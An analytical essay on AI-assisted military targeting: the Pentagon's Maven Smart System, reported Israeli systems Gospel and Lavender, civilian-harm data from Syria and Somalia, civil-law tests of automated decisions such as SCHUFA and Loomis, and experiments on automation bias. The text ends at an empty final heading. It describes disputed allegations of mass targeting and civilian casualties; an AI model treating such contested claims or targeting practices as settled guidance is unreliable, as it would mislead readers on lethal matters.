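The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, has been the main industry partner since. The project produced the Maven Smart System, a platform that puts detections from Maven's computer vision and many other sources on one map. Users can take a target from detection to strike without changing systems.

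Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death* transcribes a public demonstration in which the Pentagon's chief AI officer moved a detection into a targeting workflow with the words "left click, right click, left click". He has also said that staff used to need eight or nine systems for the same work. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, insists that people will always make the final decisions on "what to shoot and what not to shoot". These statements are good evidence of what the interface can do and of official policy, but much weaker evidence of how carefully people use the interface in a war.

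Probasco interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and attended a development exercise. She reports that the army's 18th Airborne Corps, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of a cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. That comparison concerns efficiency and does not show how often either cell picked the wrong object. The live rounds in the exercises were fired at practice targets. Army leaders hope that firing units will eventually make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 shared those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

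Large language models have since added another layer of processing. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that they can take in thousands of detections, look for patterns over time and help analysts work out an enemy's intentions. An officer who types a question then reads a summary instead of the detections, and the model has determined what the summary leaves out. The model in Maven has been Claude, made by Anthropic, which is now in dispute with the Pentagon over the terms of Claude's use.

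Approval can also be the last human step. Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, based on conversations with Palantir representatives in May 2026, that parts of the platform can run automatically once an operator approves a target, with the system linking sensor to weapon. Anything the earlier steps left out would then stay out unless someone looked again later in the process.

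### Targets per day and the war with Iran

Manson gives the best-known figures for Maven's speed. The system could process around 1,000 targets a day before it used language models and 5,000 a day with them, GZERO Media reports. These figures measure processing capacity. An officer may reject a processed target or never look at it, and most processed targets may never be attacked.

Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Central Command says it hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran and more than 12,000 by early April. The first-day total resembles the older capacity figure, but probably by coincidence. Staff can list airbases and missile sites long before a war, so the total does not show that software found 1,000 targets that day. Manson adds that it "doesn't have to be because of AI".

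CSIS claims more, calling the first day's strikes a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Maven Smart System, but it gives no baseline. It also cites an anonymous official in Manson's book who credited language models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed. That matches the increase from 1,000 to 5,000, so both figures may come from the same claim.

If officers spent ten minutes on each of 5,000 targets a day, they would need about 833 working hours, or 104 people on eight-hour shifts. A large command may have that many people, so the capacity figure does not prove that anyone is skipping checks. Manson still believes the pace is quietly eroding the ability to verify targets. Outsiders can rarely test this in individual cases. Khlaaf, for example, considers it unclear whether AI played any part in the strike on a school in Minab in the war's first days.

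### Gospel and Lavender

Israel has disclosed much less about its own systems. Most of the public account comes from anonymous intelligence officers who spoke to the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call. They described Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) as a system that identifies buildings and facilities to bomb. According to The Conversation's summary, it reportedly generates targets "almost automatically", and a former officer called it "a mass assassination factory". RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published after the first reports, argues that a model of this kind has a more limited role in the targeting cycle. It also concedes that outsiders cannot fully check the claims unless the Israel Defense Forces open their systems.

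Six intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that the army used Lavender to list as many as 37,000 people as targets because they allegedly belonged to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad (Yuval Abraham, *‘Lavender’*, April 2024). They said that during the first weeks of the war the army relied on the list almost completely and did not require officers to check thoroughly why the machine had marked someone. One source quoted by Longreads (2024) spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

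The IDF rejects the central claim. On the day the reports appeared, it said that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" (The Washington Times, 2024). It also told the Guardian that it directs strikes only at military targets and operatives and follows the rules on proportionality and precautions. Nover points out in *Israel's lethal AI* that the IDF did not deny that Lavender exists. A few days later, UPI (2024) reported that an IDF spokesman had defended Lavender as a tool for collecting and analysing information about alleged Hamas targets before operations.

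The IDF and the anonymous officers disagree partly about what counts as identifying someone. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) infers from the IDF's technical description that Lavender stores intelligence and displays persons of interest as a layer, which the software fills automatically within parameters that people set beforehand. If that is right, a person's name can appear among suspected operatives before any analyst has considered that person, even if the software is called a database. It would then matter whether analysts treated the entry as a lead to investigate or as a finding. The IDF and the officers contradict each other on this, and nobody has published records that would settle it.

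According to Ynetnews, the IDF approved extensive use of Lavender after the intelligence unit checked a random sample of the system's predictions and found 90 per cent of them accurate. If the sample came from people Lavender had marked, and the rate held across the list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were not operatives. The rate may not hold, because it depends on the threshold. The Conversation notes that people can define the features of a target as strictly or as loosely as they like, and a looser definition brings in weaker matches that the original sample may not have contained.

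A 20-second check on each of 37,000 people adds up to about 206 hours of work. But for finding those 3,700 errors, what the reviewer checks matters more than how long the check takes. Checking that the target is male can catch a woman whom the software marked by mistake, but not a man who has the same name as a militant or who inherited a militant's phone.

Before anyone considered a particular house, IDF commanders had reportedly decided that 15 or 20 civilian deaths were acceptable for each junior operative. Another system, Where's Daddy?, reportedly alerted the military when a targeted man came home, often to his family. According to +972 sources cited by Fortune (2024), some systems often misjudged how many other people were in the building. If these accounts are accurate, the officer with 20 seconds received a name, a time and a place from software, a limit on deaths from a superior,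 and possibly a wrong number of residents to compare with that limit. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four of the digital tools the Israeli military uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

### The strike at Barisha

A 2019 strike in Syria is a rare case in which one account includes a named survivor, a detection by Maven and a human decision. That account, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published jointly with The Intercept, combines what Manson's book disclosed about the software with the survivor's earlier testimony to the American broadcaster NPR.

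American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Most of their surveillance was on the compound. A farm labourer named Barakat was about 300 metres away, on his way home from an olive press with two friends. Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters hit Barakat's vehicle. He lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. His friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died. The US military rejected his claim of harm. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

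On this account, the software correctly marked a vehicle, as its developers built it to do, and a test of detection accuracy would count that as a success. Somebody then had to conclude that the vehicle was a threat, and the account does not establish what evidence the commander had for that or how long the decision took. The detection still mattered, because without it the watchers might have gone on missing the vehicle, and nobody would have had a decision to make about it.

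Some retellings also make the connection between the detection and the dead men seem more direct than it is. Shabibi writes that Maven detected "a vehicle" as Barakat's headed south, which implies that the two were the same but doesn't say so. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, an entry in an online register of AI incidents, says they were the same, but its only source is the Intercept version of Shabibi's article. The detected vehicle was probably Barakat's, given the time and place, but the US military has not confirmed this.

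### Somalia before and after Maven

In the same investigation, Shabibi looked for a pattern across many strikes. Maven reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017, according to Manson. Shabibi compared the two years before that date with the two years after, using the records of Airwars, an organisation that monitors civilian harm. According to The Intercept (2020), Airwars built these records from official American statements, local news, social media and military documents that journalists had obtained.

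Airwars recorded 64 alleged American strikes in the period before Maven and 153 in the period after it. Its minimum count of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79. Civilians were reportedly killed or injured in roughly one strike in seven in the first period and more than one in five in the second. These figures come from Bot Mutiny's report on the full Intercept article.

The growth in the number of strikes accounts for most of the rise in deaths. The earlier period had about 0.39 civilian deaths per strike. At that rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so about 35 of the 54 additional deaths can be attributed to the growth in strikes and about 19 to a higher toll per strike. The software may still have contributed to the growth in strikes, since one purpose of Maven was to find more targets, and more targets can mean more strikes. One in seven of the earlier period's 64 strikes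 is only about nine, so a single very deadly incident could noticeably change the earlier rate.

Any of several other changes in the same years could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm from each. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Officers further down the chain of command could then approve strikes, the military used private contractors more, and, according to The Intercept, the rule requiring near certainty that no civilians would be harmed was loosened. The extent of the change in rules is disputed. Informed Comment (2018) reported that in April 2017 the American general in charge of operations in Africa told journalists he would keep the near-certainty standard. His remark also shows that the new policy was in place at least eight months before Maven, so the "before" period already includes some of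 its effects.

The counts are also uncertain. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that several forces operate in Somalia, so a count with broad criteria can include another country's attack as American. A separate Airwars page, *US Forces in Somalia*, estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007 from incidents with at least fair evidence. The study's two periods have a combined minimum of 104, which is above the low end of that estimate even though the estimate covers almost 19 years. Either the study included allegations that the estimate leaves out, or Airwars has revised its records. Official figures are no more reliable. In 2019, US Africa Command claimed that more than 100 strikes since 2017 had killed no civilians, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* reported,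 but American forces have since confirmed five deaths.

A stronger study would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes, under the same rules, that did not. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and it may not know. One of the American strikes in Iraq in February 2024 killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior official said at the time that AI had helped target those strikes. But when Airwars (2026) and The Independent asked about al-Rawi in a joint investigation, a military spokesperson claimed there was "no way of knowing" whether particular airstrikes had used AI.

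Shabibi concludes only that the Somalia data contain no evidence for advocates' claim that Maven reduces harm, and that conclusion holds up. The data do not show that Maven increased harm either. If 100 civilians would have died under the looser rules alone, then 79 deaths would mean that something, possibly the software, had saved lives. Nobody can observe how many would have died without Maven, and comparing the two periods gives no way to estimate it.

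### The case for machine recommendations

Supporters compare the software with how staff worked before they had it. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who led Project Maven, says that analysts once spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Drones in Iraq and Afghanistan recorded footage that nobody ever watched. In 2022, the technology chief of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a day of its images. Software that examines all the video could in principle save a family that appears only in footage nobody would otherwise have watched.

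Detection could also help protect civilians. Software that can detect a car people had missed, as it did near Barisha, could also detect a bus approaching a target. CSIS says Maven shows information about civilian populations in the same interface as the targets, and a Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that the technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. These benefits depend on what developers choose, early in the process, to train the model to detect. If they train it to find only guns and launchers, it won't draw a box around the driver standing next to a gun. Published accounts of Maven's performance cover speed and staffing, and do not report how often it finds civilians.

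Commanders decide how to use the time that faster processing saves. If a cell needs ten hours to prepare 20 targets and software cuts that to two, the commander can use the other eight hours to check the 20 more thoroughly or to prepare 80 more. The army's hope of 1,000 decisions an hour suggests a preference for more targets, and RUSI's commentator thinks Israel's use of AI in Gaza has been more about speed than accuracy.

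In comments to Task & Purpose, retired Lieutenant General David Deptula accepts AI that supports the sequence of steps leading to a strike, but distinguishes it from AI that controls the sequence. For him and Admiral Cooper, the safeguard is that a person decides whether to strike. This protects against some errors, such as a nominated ambulance that the officer recognises. It protects much less against omissions, because an officer cannot take account of a driver whom the display doesn't show or choose a better target that scored 0.74. Staff could look for such omissions by reviewing a random sample of what fell below the threshold, though this would use some of the time that the software saves.

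## When a recommendation counts as the decision in civil law

A bank that refuses a loan because of a credit score it has bought is in much the same position as an officer who approves a strike nominated by software. Both are acting on a software assessment, though they are free to disregard it. If the loan applicant complains, it matters whether the software or the bank's staff made the decision, because some legal rights apply only to automated decisions. Courts and legislatures have used two kinds of test to settle this, one based on how strongly the outcome follows the score and the other on whether a human reviewer had the authority, information and time to reach a different result.

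### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells banks and other businesses how likely a consumer is to pay. It groups each consumer with people who have similar characteristics and assumes that the consumer will behave as they have. According to the regional chamber of commerce IHK Saarland, SCHUFA sent a bank a score of about 86 per cent for one woman and rated her risk as markedly raised to high. The bank refused her a loan. When she asked for an explanation, SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

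Her complaint reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), refers to her as OQ. The case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that national law authorises with safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented.

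The Court considered three conditions. There must be a decision, and the Court held that this word is broad enough to cover the calculation of a score. The decision must rest solely on automated processing, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation did. It must also have a legal or similarly significant effect. On this condition, the Court relied on the referring German court's finding that banks almost always refused a consumer's loan application when the score was low. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a client "draws strongly" on it in this way.

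The Court applied the words "solely automated" to the calculation of the score, in which no person took part. It used the bank's behaviour only to show that the calculation had serious effects. On this reasoning, the calculation would still be a solely automated decision if a bank employee signed each refusal, as long as refusals kept following low scores.

The Court reasoned mainly that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could decline to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain it because it generally lacks the information. The Berlin lawyer Beata Hubrig, in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026), calls the old arrangement organised irresponsibility, in which the bank and SCHUFA each sent the customer to the other.

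The judgment did not ban credit scoring. It left the German court to assess whether German law contained a valid exception, according to the CJEU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023). The German court also made the finding about "almost all cases", which the CJEU did not test. A lender that often grants loans to people with low scores could fall outside the ruling.

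### Explanation and proof

A second CJEU case concerned what a person who has been scored is entitled to know. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet. The contract would have cost her 10 euros a month (CDBF, *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*). In February 2025, the Court held that she was entitled to an explanation that let her understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, but does not have to disclose the algorithm. If it claims trade secrecy, an authority or court weighs the competing interests. The German advice article *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner* (2026) adds that a complex formula is not a sufficient explanation,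 but that showing how different data would have changed the result can help.

An explanation of that second kind would also help the officer. With only a score of 0.78, the officer has nothing to check. If the software also showed that the hull length matched the profile but a tree hid the turret, the officer would know what to look for in the video.

After the SCHUFA judgment, rejected customers had to prove that a score had determined a bank's internal decision. A regional court in Bavaria presumed this influence, subject to rebuttal, wherever the agency's client had paid for its service (LG Bayreuth, *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall*, 2025). Austria's highest administrative court, the VwGH (2026), has also adopted the CJEU's approach, asking whether the score played a decisive role in the third party's decision.

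On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on claims by four people who wanted SCHUFA to explain their scores. According to Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026), the court held that claimants must show that they suffered a disadvantage, but it presumes that a score was decisive if SCHUFA sent it to a business that turned the person down soon afterwards. The court sent the four cases back because the lower court had never established whether a score had determined any contract decision, as Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* (2026) explains.

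SCHUFA can rebut the presumption. Timing proves only that the business had the score when it refused, not that it relied on the score, but a customer cannot prove more. SCHUFA may not know the business's reasons either, so it will often need evidence from the business for a rebuttal.

A new German provision on scoring applies from 20 November 2026. The industry association Bitkom (2026) supported its aim of restoring legal certainty after the SCHUFA judgment but complained that the February draft failed to do so. Reuters reported that the provision obliges SCHUFA to explain its calculations even if the person has suffered no disadvantage, but Hubrig expects it to still require the score to have been decisive.

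### Meaningful human involvement

Section 80 of Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* classes a decision as solely automated when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. The Act loosens the restrictions on such decisions but keeps safeguards, including the right to have a person intervene. The law firm Kennedys notes in *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* that the Act does not define "meaningful" but allows ministers to do so in regulations.

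Regulators had described the reviewer's task before the Act. The EU's data protection authorities, in their 2018 revised guidelines on Article 22, required a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the machine's output without any real influence on the result does not count. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office has likewise expected reviewers to weigh and interpret a recommendation and to consider factors the system left out. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on London's public services written with the law firm Shoosmiths, adds that review should be timely.

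A reviewer can therefore lack the authority, information or time to review a recommendation properly. A junior clerk may see that a score is wrong but have no power to depart from it, while a manager with that power may see only the score. Another reviewer may have both the power and the information but have 400 files to finish that day. The law sets no minimum review time, but a reviewer cannot consider all the relevant data in less time than it takes to read them.

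The Act also includes an element of the first kind of test. The law firm DAC Beachcroft points out that anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on automated profiling. Heavy reliance weighs against a finding of meaningful involvement but does not rule it out. The SCHUFA judgment came after the United Kingdom left the EU, so British courts may take account of it but are not bound by it. They could decide that a score is only preparation for somebody else's decision.

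### State v. Loomis

In 2013, prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part, but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and no contest to taking a car. Before sentencing, the judge received a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates a person's risk of reoffending by comparing them with a group of similar people. It rated Loomis a high risk. The judge cited the report and sentenced him to six years in prison, as ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances* recounts. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not challenge a secret formula and that the program should not have taken his sex into account.

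In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's challenge to the use of a COMPAS risk score at his sentencing. The court held that judges may consider such scores, but not to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and that they must explain which other factors support the sentence. Reports containing a score must also warn the judge about its weaknesses, including the secrecy of the formula and concerns that such tools overrate the risk from minority offenders. Loomis's sentence stood because the judge had relied on independent factors and said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

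The weak point of the instruction is the word "determinative". Suppose a judge would have given four years on the offence and the criminal record alone, but gives six after reading a high score. The judge can truthfully list the offence and the record as independent factors, and someone reading the list would not learn that the score added two years. In ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, the law professor Christopher Slobogin said that, all else being equal, a high score makes the minimum sentence much less likely, so judges may struggle to follow the instruction. *State v. Loomis* (2017), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, doubted that the warnings would help, since judges are in no position to evaluate the tools.

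Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result, but concluded in her concurrence in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* that a court using such a tool must put "a meaningful process of reasoning" on the record. An appeal court can use that record to check the judge's reasons, but not to determine how the judge would have ruled without seeing the score.

The CJEU and the Wisconsin court both considered how much an outcome depended on a score. The CJEU relied on a pattern across many loan applications, while the Wisconsin court relied largely on one judge's account of a single sentencing decision. A pattern is harder to explain away, but it is weak evidence about any individual decision.

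### The officer under each test

In the earlier example, the software listed 20 vehicles at a threshold of 0.75, and 14 of them were guns. At 0.90, it listed nine vehicles, and eight were guns. In the table, four officers receive these lists, and all have full authority to refuse.

| What the officer has | What the officer does | Does the strike follow the nomination? | Could the officer judge the target? |
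|---|---|---|---|
| Ten seconds, a dot on a map and a score | Approves all 20 | Always | No |
| Several minutes and live video | Approves the 14 guns | In 70 per cent of cases | Yes |
| Several minutes and live video | Approves eight of nine, all guns | In 89 per cent of cases | Yes |
| Ten seconds, a dot on a map and a score | Rejects six of 20 on a hunch | In 70 per cent of cases | No |

In the first row, the nomination is the decision under the CJEU's reasoning, and the officer's approval is not meaningful involvement under the British test.

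The tests give different results in the last two rows. The third officer is as careful as the second but has better recommendations, so approvals follow nominations more closely. A test of dependence alone would rate this officer as closer to a rubber stamp because the software had improved. The fourth officer looks as independent as the second but rejects nominations on hunches. If those hunches are no better than chance, six rejections will remove on average fewer than two of the six vehicles that are not guns, and the other four or so will be attacked.

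The reviewer test therefore describes an individual approval better, but an armed force can satisfy much of it on paper by giving officers the power to refuse and a button that opens the video. If those officers then approve every nomination for a month, including some that later prove wrong, there is good reason to ask whether they ever opened the video. Dependence is most useful as a warning sign to investigate what the reviewers could see and do.

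Neither test deals well with a careful officer whose display is incomplete. If the software marked a vehicle because of an intercepted call that the officer is not cleared to see, the officer cannot consider all the relevant data, however long the review takes. The SCHUFA judgment is the most useful of the three authorities here because it makes the producer of a score answerable for it separately from whoever acts on it. The military equivalent would be to require the people who set the profile and the threshold to account for a nomination, even when an officer has approved the strike.

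*Loomis* is harder to apply to targeting. Loomis was already before the judge when the score arrived, so it makes sense to ask whether he would have received the same sentence without it. The officer would probably never have considered this vehicle without the nomination, so by that test even the most careful approval depends on the software. The Wisconsin court's other requirement, independent support, fits better. Video that shows a gun barrel meets it, but a language model's summary of the detection that produced the score does not, because it adds no independent evidence.

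### Where the comparison stops

None of these rules governs a strike. The GDPR does not cover national security, and the EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The cases are useful only as analogies, and they fit some targeting systems better than others. A credit score predicts what a person will do, which a bank employee cannot check by looking, whereas an officer with a clear picture may be able to see whether a vehicle is an ambulance. A system that rates people, as Israel's Lavender reportedly did, is a closer parallel to credit scoring. If the anonymous officers' account of 20-second checks is accurate, those reviewers had too little information and time to pass the British test. The Israeli military disputes that account.

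Civil law also classifies decisions as automated for a different purpose, which is to give rights to the person affected. The classification does not mean that the result was wrong, since a fully automated loan refusal may be correct. Similarly, an hour of consideration by an officer does not by itself make a strike lawful.

Those rights depend on the person knowing that a score exists. A German consumer can ask SCHUFA for a copy of her data, which can show who received her score and when. She can then use the timing to invoke the court's presumption. Survivors of a strike have no comparable way to discover that software nominated their vehicle as a target. Even the American military said it could not tell which of its February 2024 strikes in Iraq had used AI.

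Much of the protection in civil law also comes after the decision. OQ could complain, and a bank that learns its information was false can still grant the loan. Loomis could appeal from prison. The ambulance crew cannot contest a nomination before the strike, and no later review can reverse the strike's effects. A check can therefore protect them only if it takes place before the officer approves the attack or while there is still time to call it off.

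## What a person's approval adds to a machine's recommendation

Suppose software recommends attacking 1,000 vehicles, and 100 of the recommendations are wrong. A reviewer who catches half of the errors lets 50 wrong attacks through, and one who catches 5 per cent lets 95 through. Both reviewers are in the loop, because no attack goes ahead until they approve it, and their approvals look the same in the records.

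An approval is an act of judgement if the person could and would have refused a bad recommendation. Otherwise the person has only confirmed what the software produced. To be able to refuse, the person needs authority, information and time, which British regulators look for when a person reviews an automated decision. The person must also use them. An officer who has ten free minutes and live video showing that the target is an ambulance could refuse the attack, but might still approve it without opening the video. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that a human in the loop may be "ornamental rather than meaningful".

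Nobody can tell from a single approval whether the reviewer assessed the recommendation or simply accepted it, since both kinds of reviewer approve a correct recommendation. The difference appears only over many recommendations, some of them wrong.

### The cost of refusing

A high number of refusals does not prove judgement either. The table shows what four reviewers would do with the same 1,000 recommendations.

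| Reviewer | Wrong ones refused (of 100) | Correct ones refused (of 900) | Wrong ones approved | Wrong share of all approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10% |
| Catches 5 per cent of errors | 5 | 0 | 95 | 9.5% |
| Catches half, but also refuses 5 per cent of correct ones | 50 | 45 | 50 | 5.5% |
| Tosses a coin | 50 | 450 | 50 | 10% |

A reviewer who decides by tossing a coin will stop about half of the wrong attacks a machine recommends, but also about half of the correct ones, so the attacks that go ahead are no more likely to be right than they were before the review. A reviewer adds judgement only by rejecting a larger share of the wrong recommendations than of the correct ones.

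Refusing correct recommendations also does harm, because those 45 guns can keep firing. As the software improves, the reviewer refuses more correct recommendations for each error caught. If only 10 recommendations in 1,000 are wrong, the reviewer who catches half stops five wrong attacks and refuses about 50 correct ones, or about ten for each error caught, compared with roughly one before. The review is still worthwhile if a wrong attack does more than ten times as much harm as leaving a gun alone, which is plausible if the mistaken target is an ambulance with people in it.

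Time limits how many errors a reviewer can catch. If 20 reviewers share 5,000 recommendations over 12 hours, each has 250 to review and, without breaks, just under three minutes for each one. (These figures are illustrative, though the American Maven system has a reported capacity of 5,000 a day.) If a proper review takes ten minutes, each reviewer has time for only 72. A reviewer who catches half of the errors in those 72 and approves the other 178 unexamined catches only about 14 per cent of all the errors.

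Witnesses raised this worry with Congress in September, saying that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). Experiments give some idea of how often real reviewers catch errors.

### West Point cadets and the public

The most relevant experiment tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. The researchers chose people aged 25 or under who had attended university, to match the cadets.

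Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's, based on the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds under time limits of ten or seven seconds. In most rounds they gave a first answer, received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then keep or change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing, and decided at random whether the advice was right.

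The main comparison uses the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. When the AI gave wrong advice in those rounds, the cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8.3 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and the public about 18.2 per cent (15.0 to 21.3). These are estimates from a statistical model. The raw figures are lower, at 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, because they are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right.

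The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made little difference to them. Neither factor had a significant effect on the matched public group.

This is encouraging, since a tendency to discount untested advice is part of good judgement. But it does not establish that military training was the cause, and Kahn and colleagues say they cannot identify it. The cadets were all at one American academy and took the survey three years later than the public, after chatbots had become familiar. They also had more background in science and engineering, and they got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the public, who did barely better than guessing.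 The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and AI background, but not for the year or the country. In that model, AI background did not significantly predict errors, which is weak evidence against the idea that teaching cadets about AI made the difference.

The cadets were also volunteers, 236 of the 529 the course director invited. They were not yet officers, and they knew that nobody would die if they were wrong.

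### Algorithm aversion

The opposite error is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject automated advice in favour of one's own judgement despite evidence that the advice is more reliable. In targeting, an officer could dismiss a correct warning that a vehicle is an ambulance.

Kahn and colleagues report aversion in 44.4 per cent of the cadets' easier rounds with AI advice and 45.1 per cent of the public's. They conclude that both groups showed aversion far more often than automation bias, and that whatever protected the cadets against bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice.

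Those percentages are probably much too high. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) classifies such answers more strictly, by comparing a person's first answer with the advice and the final answer. Over-reliance is switching from a right answer to follow wrong advice, and under-reliance is keeping a wrong answer despite right advice. If the advice matches the first answer, nobody can tell whether the person relied on it.

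The West Point count appears to include many rounds in which the cadet and the software agreed from the start. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, and about 44 per cent of these, or roughly 519, came with AI advice. The paper's total is 516, so it can hardly have left out the rounds of agreement. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, saw the software agree and kept the answer would then count as averse to algorithms. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, that their measure cannot separate distrust of the software from confidence in one's own answer.

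The West Point figures are not good evidence that aversion is the more common error in general, though it may be. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review of studies of people working with AI that found under-reliance more often than over-reliance, but with large differences between contexts.

An officer who sees the machine's nomination of a target before forming a view has no earlier judgement of their own to compare with it. If that officer approves 95 per cent of nominations, nobody can tell from the log whether the officer agreed with them or merely went along.

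### Earlier experiments

The public group came from a larger study, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China and six other countries. People with the least background in AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. That chance rose to 25 per cent as background increased, then fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain this as a form of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it.

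The advice was sometimes right, so changing an answer wasn't always a mistake. The figures therefore measure willingness to follow advice more than error. They still suggest a risk for armed forces that give their reviewers a short introduction to AI, because it could move people from being wary of the advice to being the most willing to follow it.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much heavier reliance. Their participants played drone operators in 12 trials. In each, they saw eight greyscale pictures of places for 0.65 seconds apiece, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its own opinion, and the participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot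 had warned that it could be wrong, and its opinions were in fact random.

The first experiment had 135 participants and the second 423. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67.3 per cent in the second. Their accuracy was 72.1 and 65.0 per cent before they heard from the robot, and fell to 53.8 and 41.3 per cent in the cases where it disagreed. When the robot agreed, participants who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, even though its agreement was random and so carried no information.

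Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements, whereas the West Point rates for wrong advice include rounds in which the participant had already made the same mistake, so the contrast does not show that cadets are seven or eight times better than civilians. The tasks also gave doubtful participants different ways to check their answers. In the easier aircraft rounds, they could compare visible features with a guide. In the drone task, they had only a fading memory of a picture they had seen for less than a second, and those who reversed their answers had been less sure of them to begin with. An officer with clear video is in a position closer to the easier aircraft rounds, while one with a dot on a map is closer to the drone task.

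Holbrook and colleagues did not try to imitate military procedures. Their participants also got no feedback on accuracy, so they could not easily learn that the robot was useless. This lack of feedback is fairly realistic, because a force that destroys a vehicle may never find out what it was.

Recommendations can also concern how much civilian harm to accept. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 62 American military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a command simulation. The cadets then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. After the adviser recommended the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their choice. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again, and about half of the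 30 returned to their original choice.

The robot and the human adviser had almost identical effects, at 49 and 48 per cent. Such a dilemma has no correct answer, so the changes are not errors in the way that misidentifying an aircraft is. But they suggest that a system that recommends a strike and states an acceptable number of deaths could alter the officer's view of what is acceptable. They also suggest that the order in which advice arrives matters, and an officer whose software presents only one recommendation gets no second one that might shift that view again.

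### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

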